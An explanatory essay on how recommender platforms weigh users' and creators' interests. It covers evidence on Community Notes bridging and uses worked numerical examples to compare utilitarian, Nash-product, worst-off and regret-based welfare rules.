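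Community Notes doesn't guarantee honest ratings. In the 2022 version, raters counted towards the final scores only if at least 66% of their early ratings matched the provisional result, which gave them a reason to guess how others would rate. *Two Fault Lines* (Andreou and Sirivianos, 2026) cites a simulation in which small coordinated groups could manipulate which notes appeared.

In a survey of Twitter users in December 2021, those who saw a note chosen by bridging were 41% less likely to agree with the misleading tweet than those who saw no note, compared with 22% for notes chosen by the old rule. Republicans were about ten percentage points more likely to find the bridging notes helpful than notes chosen by simpler methods, and Democrats about three points. When Twitter randomly showed or hid notes during normal use, people who saw them were 25–34% less likely to like or retweet the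 post. Wojcik and colleagues, who ran these studies, all worked at Twitter, but they randomised their comparisons.

The switch may also have changed how volunteers behave. Bertani, Mohammadi and Yasseri (2026), in *Algorithmic Intervention Decreases Polarization in Content Moderation*, compared the months before and after the switch in February 2022. A measure of how neatly raters divided into two opposing camps fell from 0.74 to 0.65, and it fell similarly among people who took part in both periods. But the share of negative interactions rose from 32% to 39%. One possible reason is that new volunteers must build a record of agreeing with the final result before they can write notes, and spotting a flaw in a note is easier than checking its sources. Ten outside evaluators gave the later notes higher marks on average, but the difference could be due to chance. Other things on the platform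 also changed during those months.

The main weakness of Community Notes is that few notes appear, and those that do appear late. Bertani and colleagues cite findings that only about 13% of posts with a proposed note ever display one, on average 26 hours after the post. Half of a post's reposts happen within about six hours. If the rate of reposting keeps halving every six hours, about 95% of reposts have happened by the time the note appears.

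Elections show the same problem. NewsGuard, a company that rates news sources, found that 93.1% of the false claims about the 2026 US midterms in its sample had no note on X, as The Straits Times reported in *X Community Notes ‘failed’ to flag US election falsehoods, study says* (2026). That figure doesn't show whether notes were missing because nobody had written them or because raters had disagreed. Disagreement can be the reason, since *Community Notes* (2025), a study of participation in different languages, cites an earlier report in which 74% of accurate notes on election misinformation failed to win enough agreement. Meta now uses bridging too, and the midterms were the first nationwide US vote since it replaced professional fact-checkers there. *Meta’s election Community Notes caught politicians — but weren’t always fact checks* (Mantzarlis, 2026) found that Meta's volunteers behaved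 differently from professionals.

The designers of a bridging system must also decide which disagreements count. X places everyone on a single scale, which mostly separates left from right. Andreou and Sirivianos refitted the basic model to 212.9 million ratings and found a second scale, which they interpret as trust in institutions such as health agencies and the mainstream press. They then looked at notes that had at least 100 ratings and barely divided people politically. X had published 71.5% of those that also caused little disagreement on the second scale, but only 11.7% of those that caused the most.

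If X added the second scale to the model, it would still have to decide what to do with the divisive notes. It could publish a note because left and right agree on it, or withhold it because people who trust institutions disagree with those who don't. Some of the unpublished notes may also be less helpful. Andreou and Sirivianos leave that choice open, though they argue that the system should recognise more than one kind of disagreement. They also found that small language communities publish fewer notes mainly because those notes get fewer ratings. X publishes 7.76% of notes in Greek, but the rate rises to 11.68%, slightly above the global rate, when they compare notes with equal numbers of ratings.

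Researchers have proposed using bridging to rank whole feeds. An ordinary recommender can use the same equation, but it ranks items by each user's full predicted rating, including the part that comes from a shared viewpoint. A bridging feed would rank posts by *i*<sub>n</sub> alone. This makes more sense for a correction, which has to be credible to everyone who sees the post, than for a guide to fighting an eviction. Tenants might find the guide invaluable while landlords call it unhelpful, and a feed that required approval from both groups would hide it from the people who need it.

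## Adding the utilities of users and producers

Voting rules avoid *interpersonal comparisons*, which are judgements that one person's gain is larger or smaller than another's loss, but they ignore how large the gains and losses are. A platform that wants to use this information, and to count creators as well as users, has to express everyone's utility in the same unit, which requires these comparisons.

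The two-creator example from the first section, which is based on the model in *Optimizing Long-term Social Welfare in Recommender Systems* (Mladenov, Creager and colleagues, 2020), shows where this judgement is needed. As before, five users prefer creator 1, three prefer creator 2, and a creator with fewer than four viewers leaves. Users still get a utility of 10 from their favourite creator, and the borderline user still gets 9 from creator 2. The only change is that creator 2's three followers now get 2 from creator 1, instead of 4.

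| In the long run | Everyone starts with their favourite | Borderline user moves to creator 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Users' total utility | 50 + 6 = 56 | 40 + 9 + 30 = 79 |
| Creator 1's audience | 8 | 4 |
| Creator 2's audience | 0 | 4 |

If only users count, the move is clearly better. To include the creators, let *w*₁ and *w*₂ be what one viewer is worth to creator 1 and creator 2, measured in the same units as the users' utility. The move raises the total if 79 + 4*w*₁ + 4*w*₂ is greater than 56 + 8*w*₁, which simplifies to

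*w*₁ − *w*₂ < 5.75.

If a viewer is worth 7 to creator 1 and 2 to creator 2, the move raises the total from 112 to 115. If a viewer is worth only 1 to creator 2, the move lowers the total to 111.

The platform can't learn these rates by watching what creators do. Creator 1's choices might show that she would give up two viewers for a sponsor, or that she prefers a steady audience to a large one. But multiplying every number in her utility function by ten would make *w*₁ ten times as large without changing any of her choices. Prices would provide a common unit, but they would give more weight to people with more money.

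### Can anyone compare two people's utility?

In the 1930s the economist Lionel Robbins turned this difficulty into a general objection. Nobody can observe whether one person's satisfaction is greater than another's, so in his view such comparisons are value judgements and don't belong in economic science. But in a 1938 comment, reprinted as *Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility* (Robbins, 1997), he called the practical implications of his disagreement with a fellow economist "very slender".

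Harsanyi, whose model of private information Myerson built on, thought that Robbins and others had exaggerated the problem. In *Interpersonal Utility Comparisons*, Harsanyi (2008) gives the example of someone who has a spare ticket to a Mozart concert and wonders which friend would enjoy it most. People answer questions like this all the time. He argues that a person's satisfaction depends on their situation and on characteristics such as their genes, education and experience. If the same psychological laws apply to everyone, a single function *V*(situation, characteristics) gives each person's utility. Comparisons between people then have a correct answer, although we know little about *V* and will often get it wrong, especially for people whose background differs from ours.

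Harsanyi makes one exception, which covers much of what recommender systems do. He imagines people who claim to love a very obscure form of abstract art that does not appeal to him. He may have no way to tell whether they enjoy it as much as they claim or are deceiving themselves. He considers this a minor problem because few moral or political decisions depend on comparing people's enjoyment of culture. But a platform that ranks music, films and videos makes such comparisons whenever one group's recommendations affect another's.

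Moulin makes a similar distinction in *Cardinal Welfarism*. The distance from someone's home to a new facility is objective, and so, largely, is the amount of a vitamin they need, but he doubts that a taste for cake or art can be measured on a common scale. On this view, a platform has better grounds for comparing two creators' loss of income than two listeners' enjoyment of a song.

In *Welfare Economics and Interpersonal Utility Comparisons*, Ng defends comparing utility between people, using the nineteenth-century economist Francis Edgeworth's idea of the smallest increase in happiness that a person can notice. Each such increase counts as one unit, whoever experiences it. Suppose one listener can notice 20 steps in enjoyment between the dullest song and the best, and another only 5. Replacing the dullest song with the best then counts four times as much for the first listener. That is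 right if she really gains four times as much happiness, but she may just be better at noticing small differences.

### Harsanyi's argument for adding

Even if we can compare utilities, it doesn't follow that we should add them up. Harsanyi offered two arguments for adding. His Aggregation Theorem measures each person's utility by the gambles they would accept. If a user is indifferent between a good video for certain and a coin toss between an excellent one and a worthless one, the good video scores halfway between the other two. Greaves, in *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi-Sen-Weymark debate on utilitarianism*, states the theorem's three conditions:

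- What is better for each person follows the standard rules for choosing between gambles, known as expected utility theory.
- What is better overall follows the same rules.
- If a gamble is at least as good as another for everyone and better for someone, it is better overall.

By the theorem, overall value must then be a weighted sum of individual utilities. To see why, suppose feed A gives one user 10 units and another user nothing, feed B does the reverse, and feed C gives them 4 each. The platform considers A and B equally good. If it chooses between them by coin toss, each user expects 5 units, so the toss is better for both users than C and therefore better overall. But a toss between two equally good feeds is as good as either feed, so A must be better than C, even though A leaves one user with nothing.

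People who care about equality for its own sake can reject the third condition. The coin toss gives both users the same chance, but one of them is certain to end up with nothing, and a platform might reasonably choose C to prevent that. Greaves also mentions the objection that people's preferences between gambles depend on their beliefs about the facts. If both users like the coin toss because each wrongly believes it favours them, their agreement isn't a strong reason to toss the coin.

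In Harsanyi's other argument, an observer doesn't know which person they will be and has an equal chance of being anyone. With the eight users, the observer would expect 56/8 = 7 units if everyone starts with their favourite and 79/8 ≈ 9.9 after the move. The philosopher John Rawls used a similar thought experiment but concluded that people in this position would choose the outcome that is best for the worst-off person. His rule also favours the move, because the lowest utility rises from 2 to 9. Neither version helps us include the creators, because the observer would have to know how being creator 1 with eight viewers compares with being a user who watches a favourite video, and that is the rate we were missing.

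Amartya Sen and John Weymark objected that a score derived from gambles may not measure wellbeing. Suppose the excellent video scores 10, the worthless one 0 and the good one 5. The user may be indifferent between the good video and a coin toss between the other two only because she dislikes risk, and the good video may give her just 3 units of wellbeing. If the platform could instead give another user 4 units, it would favor the first user if it used her score of 5, but the second if it used her wellbeing of 3.

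Greaves defends Harsanyi on this point by arguing that before decision theory, words like "wellbeing" had no precise scale, so there was no fact about whether the good video was worth 3 or 5. Harsanyi proposed a scale and then asked what follows from it, so the dispute is largely about the meaning of a word. But she accepts another criticism, that the theorem supports only a *weighted* sum. Each person's gambles fix a scale for that person alone and don't show how one person's unit compares with another's, so the theorem allows any positive values of *w*₁ and *w*₂.

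### Which comparisons each rule needs

Sen showed that different welfare functions need different comparisons of utility. *On Weights and Measures* (Sen, 1977) treats moral principles as limits on the information that a decision may use. Under a rule based only on utilities, for example, it is irrelevant that creator 1 built her audience over ten years while a rival bought fake followers, though that fact might be decisive under a theory of rights or entitlements.

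The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory* sets out what several common rules require. In a recommender, they would work as follows:

| Rule | What the platform must be able to compare |
|---|---|
| Maximize the sum | The size of one person's gain and another's loss |
| Help the worst-off person | Who is better off than whom |
| Minimize the number of people below zero | Whether each person is better or worse off than some fixed point, such as never having opened the app |
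| Maximize a sum that gives extra weight to people with low utility | All of the above |

With any one of these comparisons, some rules satisfy the analogues of Arrow's conditions, but knowing how strong each person's preferences are on a private scale isn't enough. If the platform can compare both levels and gains, a 1978 theorem by Robert Deschamps and Louis Gevers leaves two options. Under Arrow-style conditions and a few others, including one that prevents the best-off person from always getting their way, a rule must either maximize the sum, except perhaps in ties, or help the worst-off person first, then the next worst-off, and so on.

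One way to create a common scale is to give each person's best outcome a score of 1 and their worst a score of 0. In the two-creator example, the borderline user's possible outcomes are 9 and 10, so dropping from 10 to 9 counts as a loss of 1, the largest possible. A follower of creator 2 who goes from 2 to 10 also gains 1, so the method treats mild and strong preferences alike. The move still raises the total because three followers gain and one user loses, but if creator 2 had only one follower who cared, the gain and the loss would cancel out. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy warns that measuring welfare by how far people's desires are satisfied also has problems with expensive tastes and with people who have learned to want less.

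The *Nash product*, which multiplies utilities instead of adding them, avoids the need for a common unit. Suppose we multiply the borderline user's utility by 30, so that her two outcomes become 300 and 270. The sum is now 40 + 300 + 6 = 346 when everyone starts with their favourite and 70 + 270 = 340 after the move. The move therefore no longer increases the sum, although nobody's preferences have changed. The product is still 112.5 times as large after the move as before, because the factor of 30 appears in both products and cancels out.

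But the product depends on where we set zero on each person's utility scale. Suppose we set the borderline user's zero at the utility she gets from creator 2, so that her outcomes are 1 and 0 instead of 10 and 9. The product after the move is then zero, so by this rule the platform should not move her. The sum is 9 lower whether or not she is moved, so it still favours the move by 23. A natural zero would be each person's utility without the platform, but as the TikTok experiment showed, that depends on who else is using it.

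A platform may also know something about the exchange rate without knowing it exactly. Sen (1970), in *Interpersonal Aggregation and Partial Comparability*, studied cases where welfare is neither fully comparable nor entirely incomparable. He ranks one outcome above another if its total is higher for every exchange rate we consider reasonable. If everyone agrees that a viewer is worth between 0 and 5 units to either creator, *w*₁ − *w*₂ can't exceed 5, so the move is better whatever the exact values are. If a viewer might be worth as much as 8 to creator 1 and as little as 1 to creator 2, the difference could be 7, and the two outcomes have no definite ranking. The platform then has to get better information or decide whose interests to favour.

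### Four rules applied to the same users

The sum, the product and the utility of the worst-off user all favour the move in the original example. A rule based on *regret* does too. Mladenov and colleagues define a user's regret as the difference between what she gets and what she would get under a policy designed entirely for her. The rules start to disagree if we suppose that the borderline user gets only 1 unit from creator 2:

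| Users only | Favourites first | Move, she gets 9 | Move, she gets 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum | 56 | 79 | 71 |
| Worst-off user | 2 | 9 | 1 |
| Product | 0.8 million | 90 million | 10 million |
| Largest regret (lower is better) | 8 | 1 | 9 |

In the last column, the move is still an improvement under the sum and the product. It fails under the other two rules because it helps three people by making one person worse off than any of them were before. The regret rule also depends on the baseline. If regret is the loss relative to the current feed, and the limit is half a unit, the platform can't move the borderline user even when she loses only 1.

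The platform can sometimes avoid the conflict by sharing the burden. Boutilier and colleagues note that random matching is one way to do this. Suppose creator 1's five followers take turns watching creator 2, who gives each of them 1 unit. Each then averages (4 × 10 + 1)/5 = 8.2 units, and nobody gets less than the 2 units the three followers got. All four rules favour this arrangement, though it works only if the users return often enough to take their turns.

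Mladenov and colleagues give another example in which the sum and the largest regret conflict. With one of their parameters set to 0.1, keeping a creator on the platform gives nine users an extra 0.1 each but gives another user 0.8 less than her favourite would. Total utility rises from 5.4 to 5.5, while the largest regret rises from 0.1 to 0.8. They suggest subtracting λ times the largest regret from the total, where λ, like *w*₁ and *w*₂, is a weight that somebody has to choose. The platform then keeps the creator only if the 0.1 gain in total utility is greater than 0.7λ, which requires λ to be below 1/7.

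The sum, the product and the worst-off rule belong to one family. Moulin looks for rules with three main properties. People whom a decision doesn't affect shouldn't influence it, multiplying everyone's utility by the same number shouldn't matter, and shifting utility from a better-off person to a worse-off one, in a way that narrows the gap between them, should never lower the score. Given some basic conditions, the only rules left are

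the sum of *u*<sup>p</sup> with *p* between 0 and 1, the sum of log *u*, and minus the sum of *u*<sup>−q</sup> with *q* above 0.

Setting *p* = 1 gives the ordinary sum. Adding logarithms ranks outcomes in the same order as multiplying utilities, so the middle rule is the Nash product. As *q* grows, the last rule gives more weight to the worst-off person. When the borderline user gets 1 unit from creator 2, this rule favours the move at *q* = 1 (−1.7 with the move, −2.0 without it) but opposes it at *q* = 2 (−1.07 with the move, −0.80 without it). A designer who accepts all of Moulin's conditions still has to decide how much inequality to tolerate.

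Moulin also has an example that resembles a shared playlist. Five colleagues must choose background music from six options, each of which pleases only some of them:

| Colleague | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Utility if they like the music | 10 | 6 | 6 | 5 | 3 |
| Utility if they don't | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

No option pleases both colleague 1 and colleague 5. The sum of utilities is highest, at 18, for music that pleases colleague 1 and either colleague 2 or colleague 3. (Moulin prints 16, but the utilities in his table add up to 18.) A rule that puts the worst-off first selects music that pleases colleagues 2, 3 and 5, for a total of 16. Somebody gets zero either way, so this rule compares the next-lowest utilities until it finds a difference. Multiplying the utilities doesn't separate the options, because every product is zero.

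The same problem makes it hard to apply the product of utilities to creators. If a creator with no viewers has a utility of zero, one such creator makes the whole product zero, and a platform with millions of creators always has at least one.

### What simulations and live tests have measured

Mladenov and colleagues tested their method in a simulator, with invented data and with data on film ratings and Twitter followers. An ordinary recommender sent each user to the best-matched creators. Theirs chose the recommendations that would give users the highest total utility once creators had decided whether to stay. In the invented data, utility is the negative of the distance between user and creator, so zero is a perfect score:

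| | Average welfare | Creators who stay |
|---|---|---|
| Tastes spread evenly, ordinary recommender | −2.41 | 43.8 |
| Tastes spread evenly, their method | −1.23 | 48.0 |
| Some tastes much more popular, ordinary recommender | −5.68 | 34.4 |
| Some tastes much more popular, their method | −3.40 | 42.0 |

The method also raised users' average utility and kept more creators in the film and Twitter data. But in the invented data, some of the users who had done best under the ordinary recommender did worse with the method.

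They also examined how the trade-off changes when users care less about each additional recommendation. When every recommendation counted equally, the largest regret of any user was 60% of average welfare, and 34.2 creators stayed on average. When each recommendation counted for only a tenth as much as the one before, the largest regret fell to 40% of average welfare, and 47.2 creators stayed. In the second case, a platform can use the later recommendations to support niche creators with little loss to the user, because she gets most of her utility from the first recommendation.

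These results are evidence that maximizing users' long-term utility can also help creators. They don't measure a trade-off between the two groups, because the method maximizes only users' utility and reports how many creators stay. A creator who stays with a tenth of her former audience counts the same as one who has gained viewers. The simulator also assumes that the platform knows users' tastes completely and that every creator needs an audience of the same size to stay.

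Live tests don't determine the exchange rate between users' and producers' utilities either. In the short-video experiment, likes per view and creator activity both rose, so the platform could adopt the change without deciding how much each side matters. A platform using the ranking formula based on Twitter's experiment still has to choose the weight on authors' responses. To learn about the trade-off, a platform would have to keep helping one side until the other began to lose. It would then know how many likes it loses for each additional active creator, but it would still have to decide whether the gain justifies the loss.

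### Fairness to users and fairness to creators

Many researchers handle the conflict by setting a fairness requirement for creators, such as exposure in proportion to quality, and then maximizing users' utility subject to it. Mladenov and colleagues start from users' utility instead, so the platform protects a creator only if her departure would harm users. Suppose two creators make equally good videos on the same subject, and one is enough to serve the whole audience. A rule based only on users' utility could give all the viewers to one of them, whereas a rule that guarantees exposure would divide the viewers between them, even if both then earned too little to continue.

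Other methods are designed to make a recommender equally accurate for different groups. Boutilier and colleagues point out that the effect of such changes on people's utility can be hard to measure. For example, a system might predict Greek and English speakers' tastes equally well when there are 50 good cookery channels in English and two in Greek. The predictions would be fair by this standard, but Greek speakers would still have much less to watch. A social choice function would reflect this difference because it depends on the utility people receive.

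Fairness can also conflict with quality. Boutilier and colleagues observe that a creator with a large budget can often make something better than ten creators could with a tenth of the money each. A few very popular works may also give a genre or community something to form around. A rule that spread attention evenly would keep some creators from becoming far richer than the rest, but it might also leave no creator with enough money to make an expensive series that many people want to discuss.

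### Goals that are in nobody's utility

Some goals concern the whole pattern of what people see. Few people would object if one group of users listened only to electronic dance music and another only to indie folk, but two groups that see completely different accounts of an election may find it hard to discuss politics with each other. Adding up the users' utilities would not reveal this loss, because each user might be happy with her own feed. Boutilier and colleagues suggest putting such concerns into the social choice function directly, for example by rewarding some overlap in what different groups see.

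Suppose 1,000 users each lose 0.2 units of utility if an explanation of a local election replaces one entertaining video in their feeds, for a total loss of 200 units. A platform that shows the explanation must value an informed public at more than 200 units, and it can't derive that value from the users' preferences about their feeds.

There are two ways to justify the decision, with different implications. The first is that users do care whether others are informed, but a system that looks at each feed separately doesn't account for this. If every user gains 0.001 units from each other person who sees the explanation, she gains about 1 unit when all the others see it and gives up 0.2, so everyone is better off by about 0.8. Nobody would watch it for this reason alone, because her own viewing benefits only other people. This is the public goods problem that mechanism design has studied since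 the 1970s. On this view, the platform is helping users get something they want.

The other justification is that an informed public matters even if no user cares about it. A platform that acts on this overrides a unanimous preference for the entertaining video, which violates the Pareto condition. It may still be right to do so, because people who can't vote yet, or who don't use the platform, may have to live with the election result, and their interests don't appear in the users' utilities. But a company needs a better reason to override its users than its own opinion about what people ought to know.

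Boutilier and colleagues acknowledge that users' utility functions could, in principle, include the benefits users get from civic knowledge. That would require a model of how today's viewing affects public debate years later. They expect simpler measures, such as the overlap between groups, to be more practical. But a simple measure can fail to track civic knowledge. For example, two groups that watch the same misleading clip about a candidate overlap even though they gain no shared knowledge from it.

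Stray and colleagues describe cases where a goal conflicts with what a user has asked for. For example, a platform might infer that a user searching for dieting videos has an eating disorder. If research indicates that such videos harm people with her condition, the platform has to weigh her wellbeing against her control over her feed. Both values concern the same person, so the conflict remains even without comparing her to anyone else.

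### Who sets the weights

The weights in a social choice function determine how much one person gives up for another, and the people affected may not agree. This makes them different from a tradeoff such as battery life against weight in a new phone, which an engineer can leave to the company that will sell it. Boutilier and colleagues ask who should help to shape the function and who should make the final decision. They call this question the elephant in the room and don't propose an answer.

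At present, the company usually decides. It knows the system best but has an interest in the result. For example, a platform that earns money from popular channels has a reason to give creator 1's audience a high weight. Stray and colleagues recommend consulting the people affected through surveys, interviews, joint design work and organised deliberation. To refine their own list of values, they used a survey and workshop with about 40 people from the Partnership on AI, whose members include companies, universities, media organisations and civil society groups. These participants know the subject well, but probably none of them represents people who post only a few cooking videos a year.

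Voting on the weights doesn't remove the problem. Suppose the eight users and two creators vote on how much a creator's audience should count, and the platform adopts the median. If the users all want a low weight and the creators want a high one, the median will be low. The platform could give each group half the votes, but then each creator's vote would count four times as much as each user's. Before anybody votes, someone has to decide who belongs to which group, how many votes each group gets and whether non-users can take part.

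A platform can't avoid choosing weights by leaving the choice to a market either. *Weighted Utilitarianism, Edgeworth, and the Market* shows that competitive markets can be seen as maximizing a weighted sum of utilities, with weights that follow the principle of "one dollar one vote". Edgeworth's alternative was "one person one vote", but equal weights also depend on a decision about what counts as one unit of utility for each person.

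Nor does a ranking formula become neutral because nobody has written down its purpose. Zhu, Cheung and Xie (2025), in *Dynamics in Two-Sided Attention Markets*, study a model in which users are drawn to items that are visible, good and already popular, and creators adjust their quality to the rewards. An item's long-run share of the audience is proportional to

(quality × visibility)<sup>1/(1 − *r*)</sup>,

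where *r*, between 0 and 1, measures how strongly users follow the crowd. Suppose two items have qualities of 0.6 and 0.5 and the platform makes them equally visible. If users ignore popularity, the better item gets 55% of the audience. If *r* is 0.5, it gets 59%, and if *r* is 0.9, it gets 86%. Equal visibility therefore leads to very unequal audiences when users copy one another. If the platform instead makes the weaker item twice as visible, with *r* at 0.5, the weaker item gets 74%.

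Zhu and colleagues prove that users' and creators' responses in this model follow the same path as a standard algorithm for minimizing a mathematical function. That function combines users' utility, creators' costs and two other terms, and it changes when the platform changes its ranking strategy. So a platform with no stated objective still pushes its users and creators towards particular outcomes. But the function doesn't measure welfare, and nobody chose it in the belief that minimizing it would be good for people. It can also have several low points, and the outcome then depends on where the market starts.

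The main argument for stating the weights openly is that the people they affect can then contest them. If the platform says it will move the borderline user because it believes *w*₁ − *w*₂ is below 5.75, creator 1 can dispute that belief. She might show that she supports a family with her income while creator 2 makes videos as a hobby. If the platform says only that its system "improves the ecosystem", she has nothing specific to challenge. Boutilier and colleagues also want tools that simulate the results of different social choice functions, because even experts will find it hard to predict how a given set of weights will affect a large platform.

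Critics can object that using numbers makes a moral choice look like a technical one. Mladenov and colleagues agree that any way of measuring fairness reflects the principles of the people who designed the system, and they say that their own approach is utilitarian and may not always be appropriate. The objection is strongest when a platform publishes precise weights with little evidence for them. It would be more honest to publish a range of weights and show which decisions would change within it. The weights still wouldn't be neutral, but people could see which judgements they disagreed with.

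Openness also gives creators a reason to exaggerate. If they know that the platform favours those who value their viewers most, creator 1 would claim a value at least 5.75 above creator 2's. The platform can prevent this by giving all creators the same fixed weight, so that nobody gains by exaggerating. But *w*₁ − *w*₂ is then always zero, and the platform would take half of creator 1's audience even if she needed it far more than creator 2 did.
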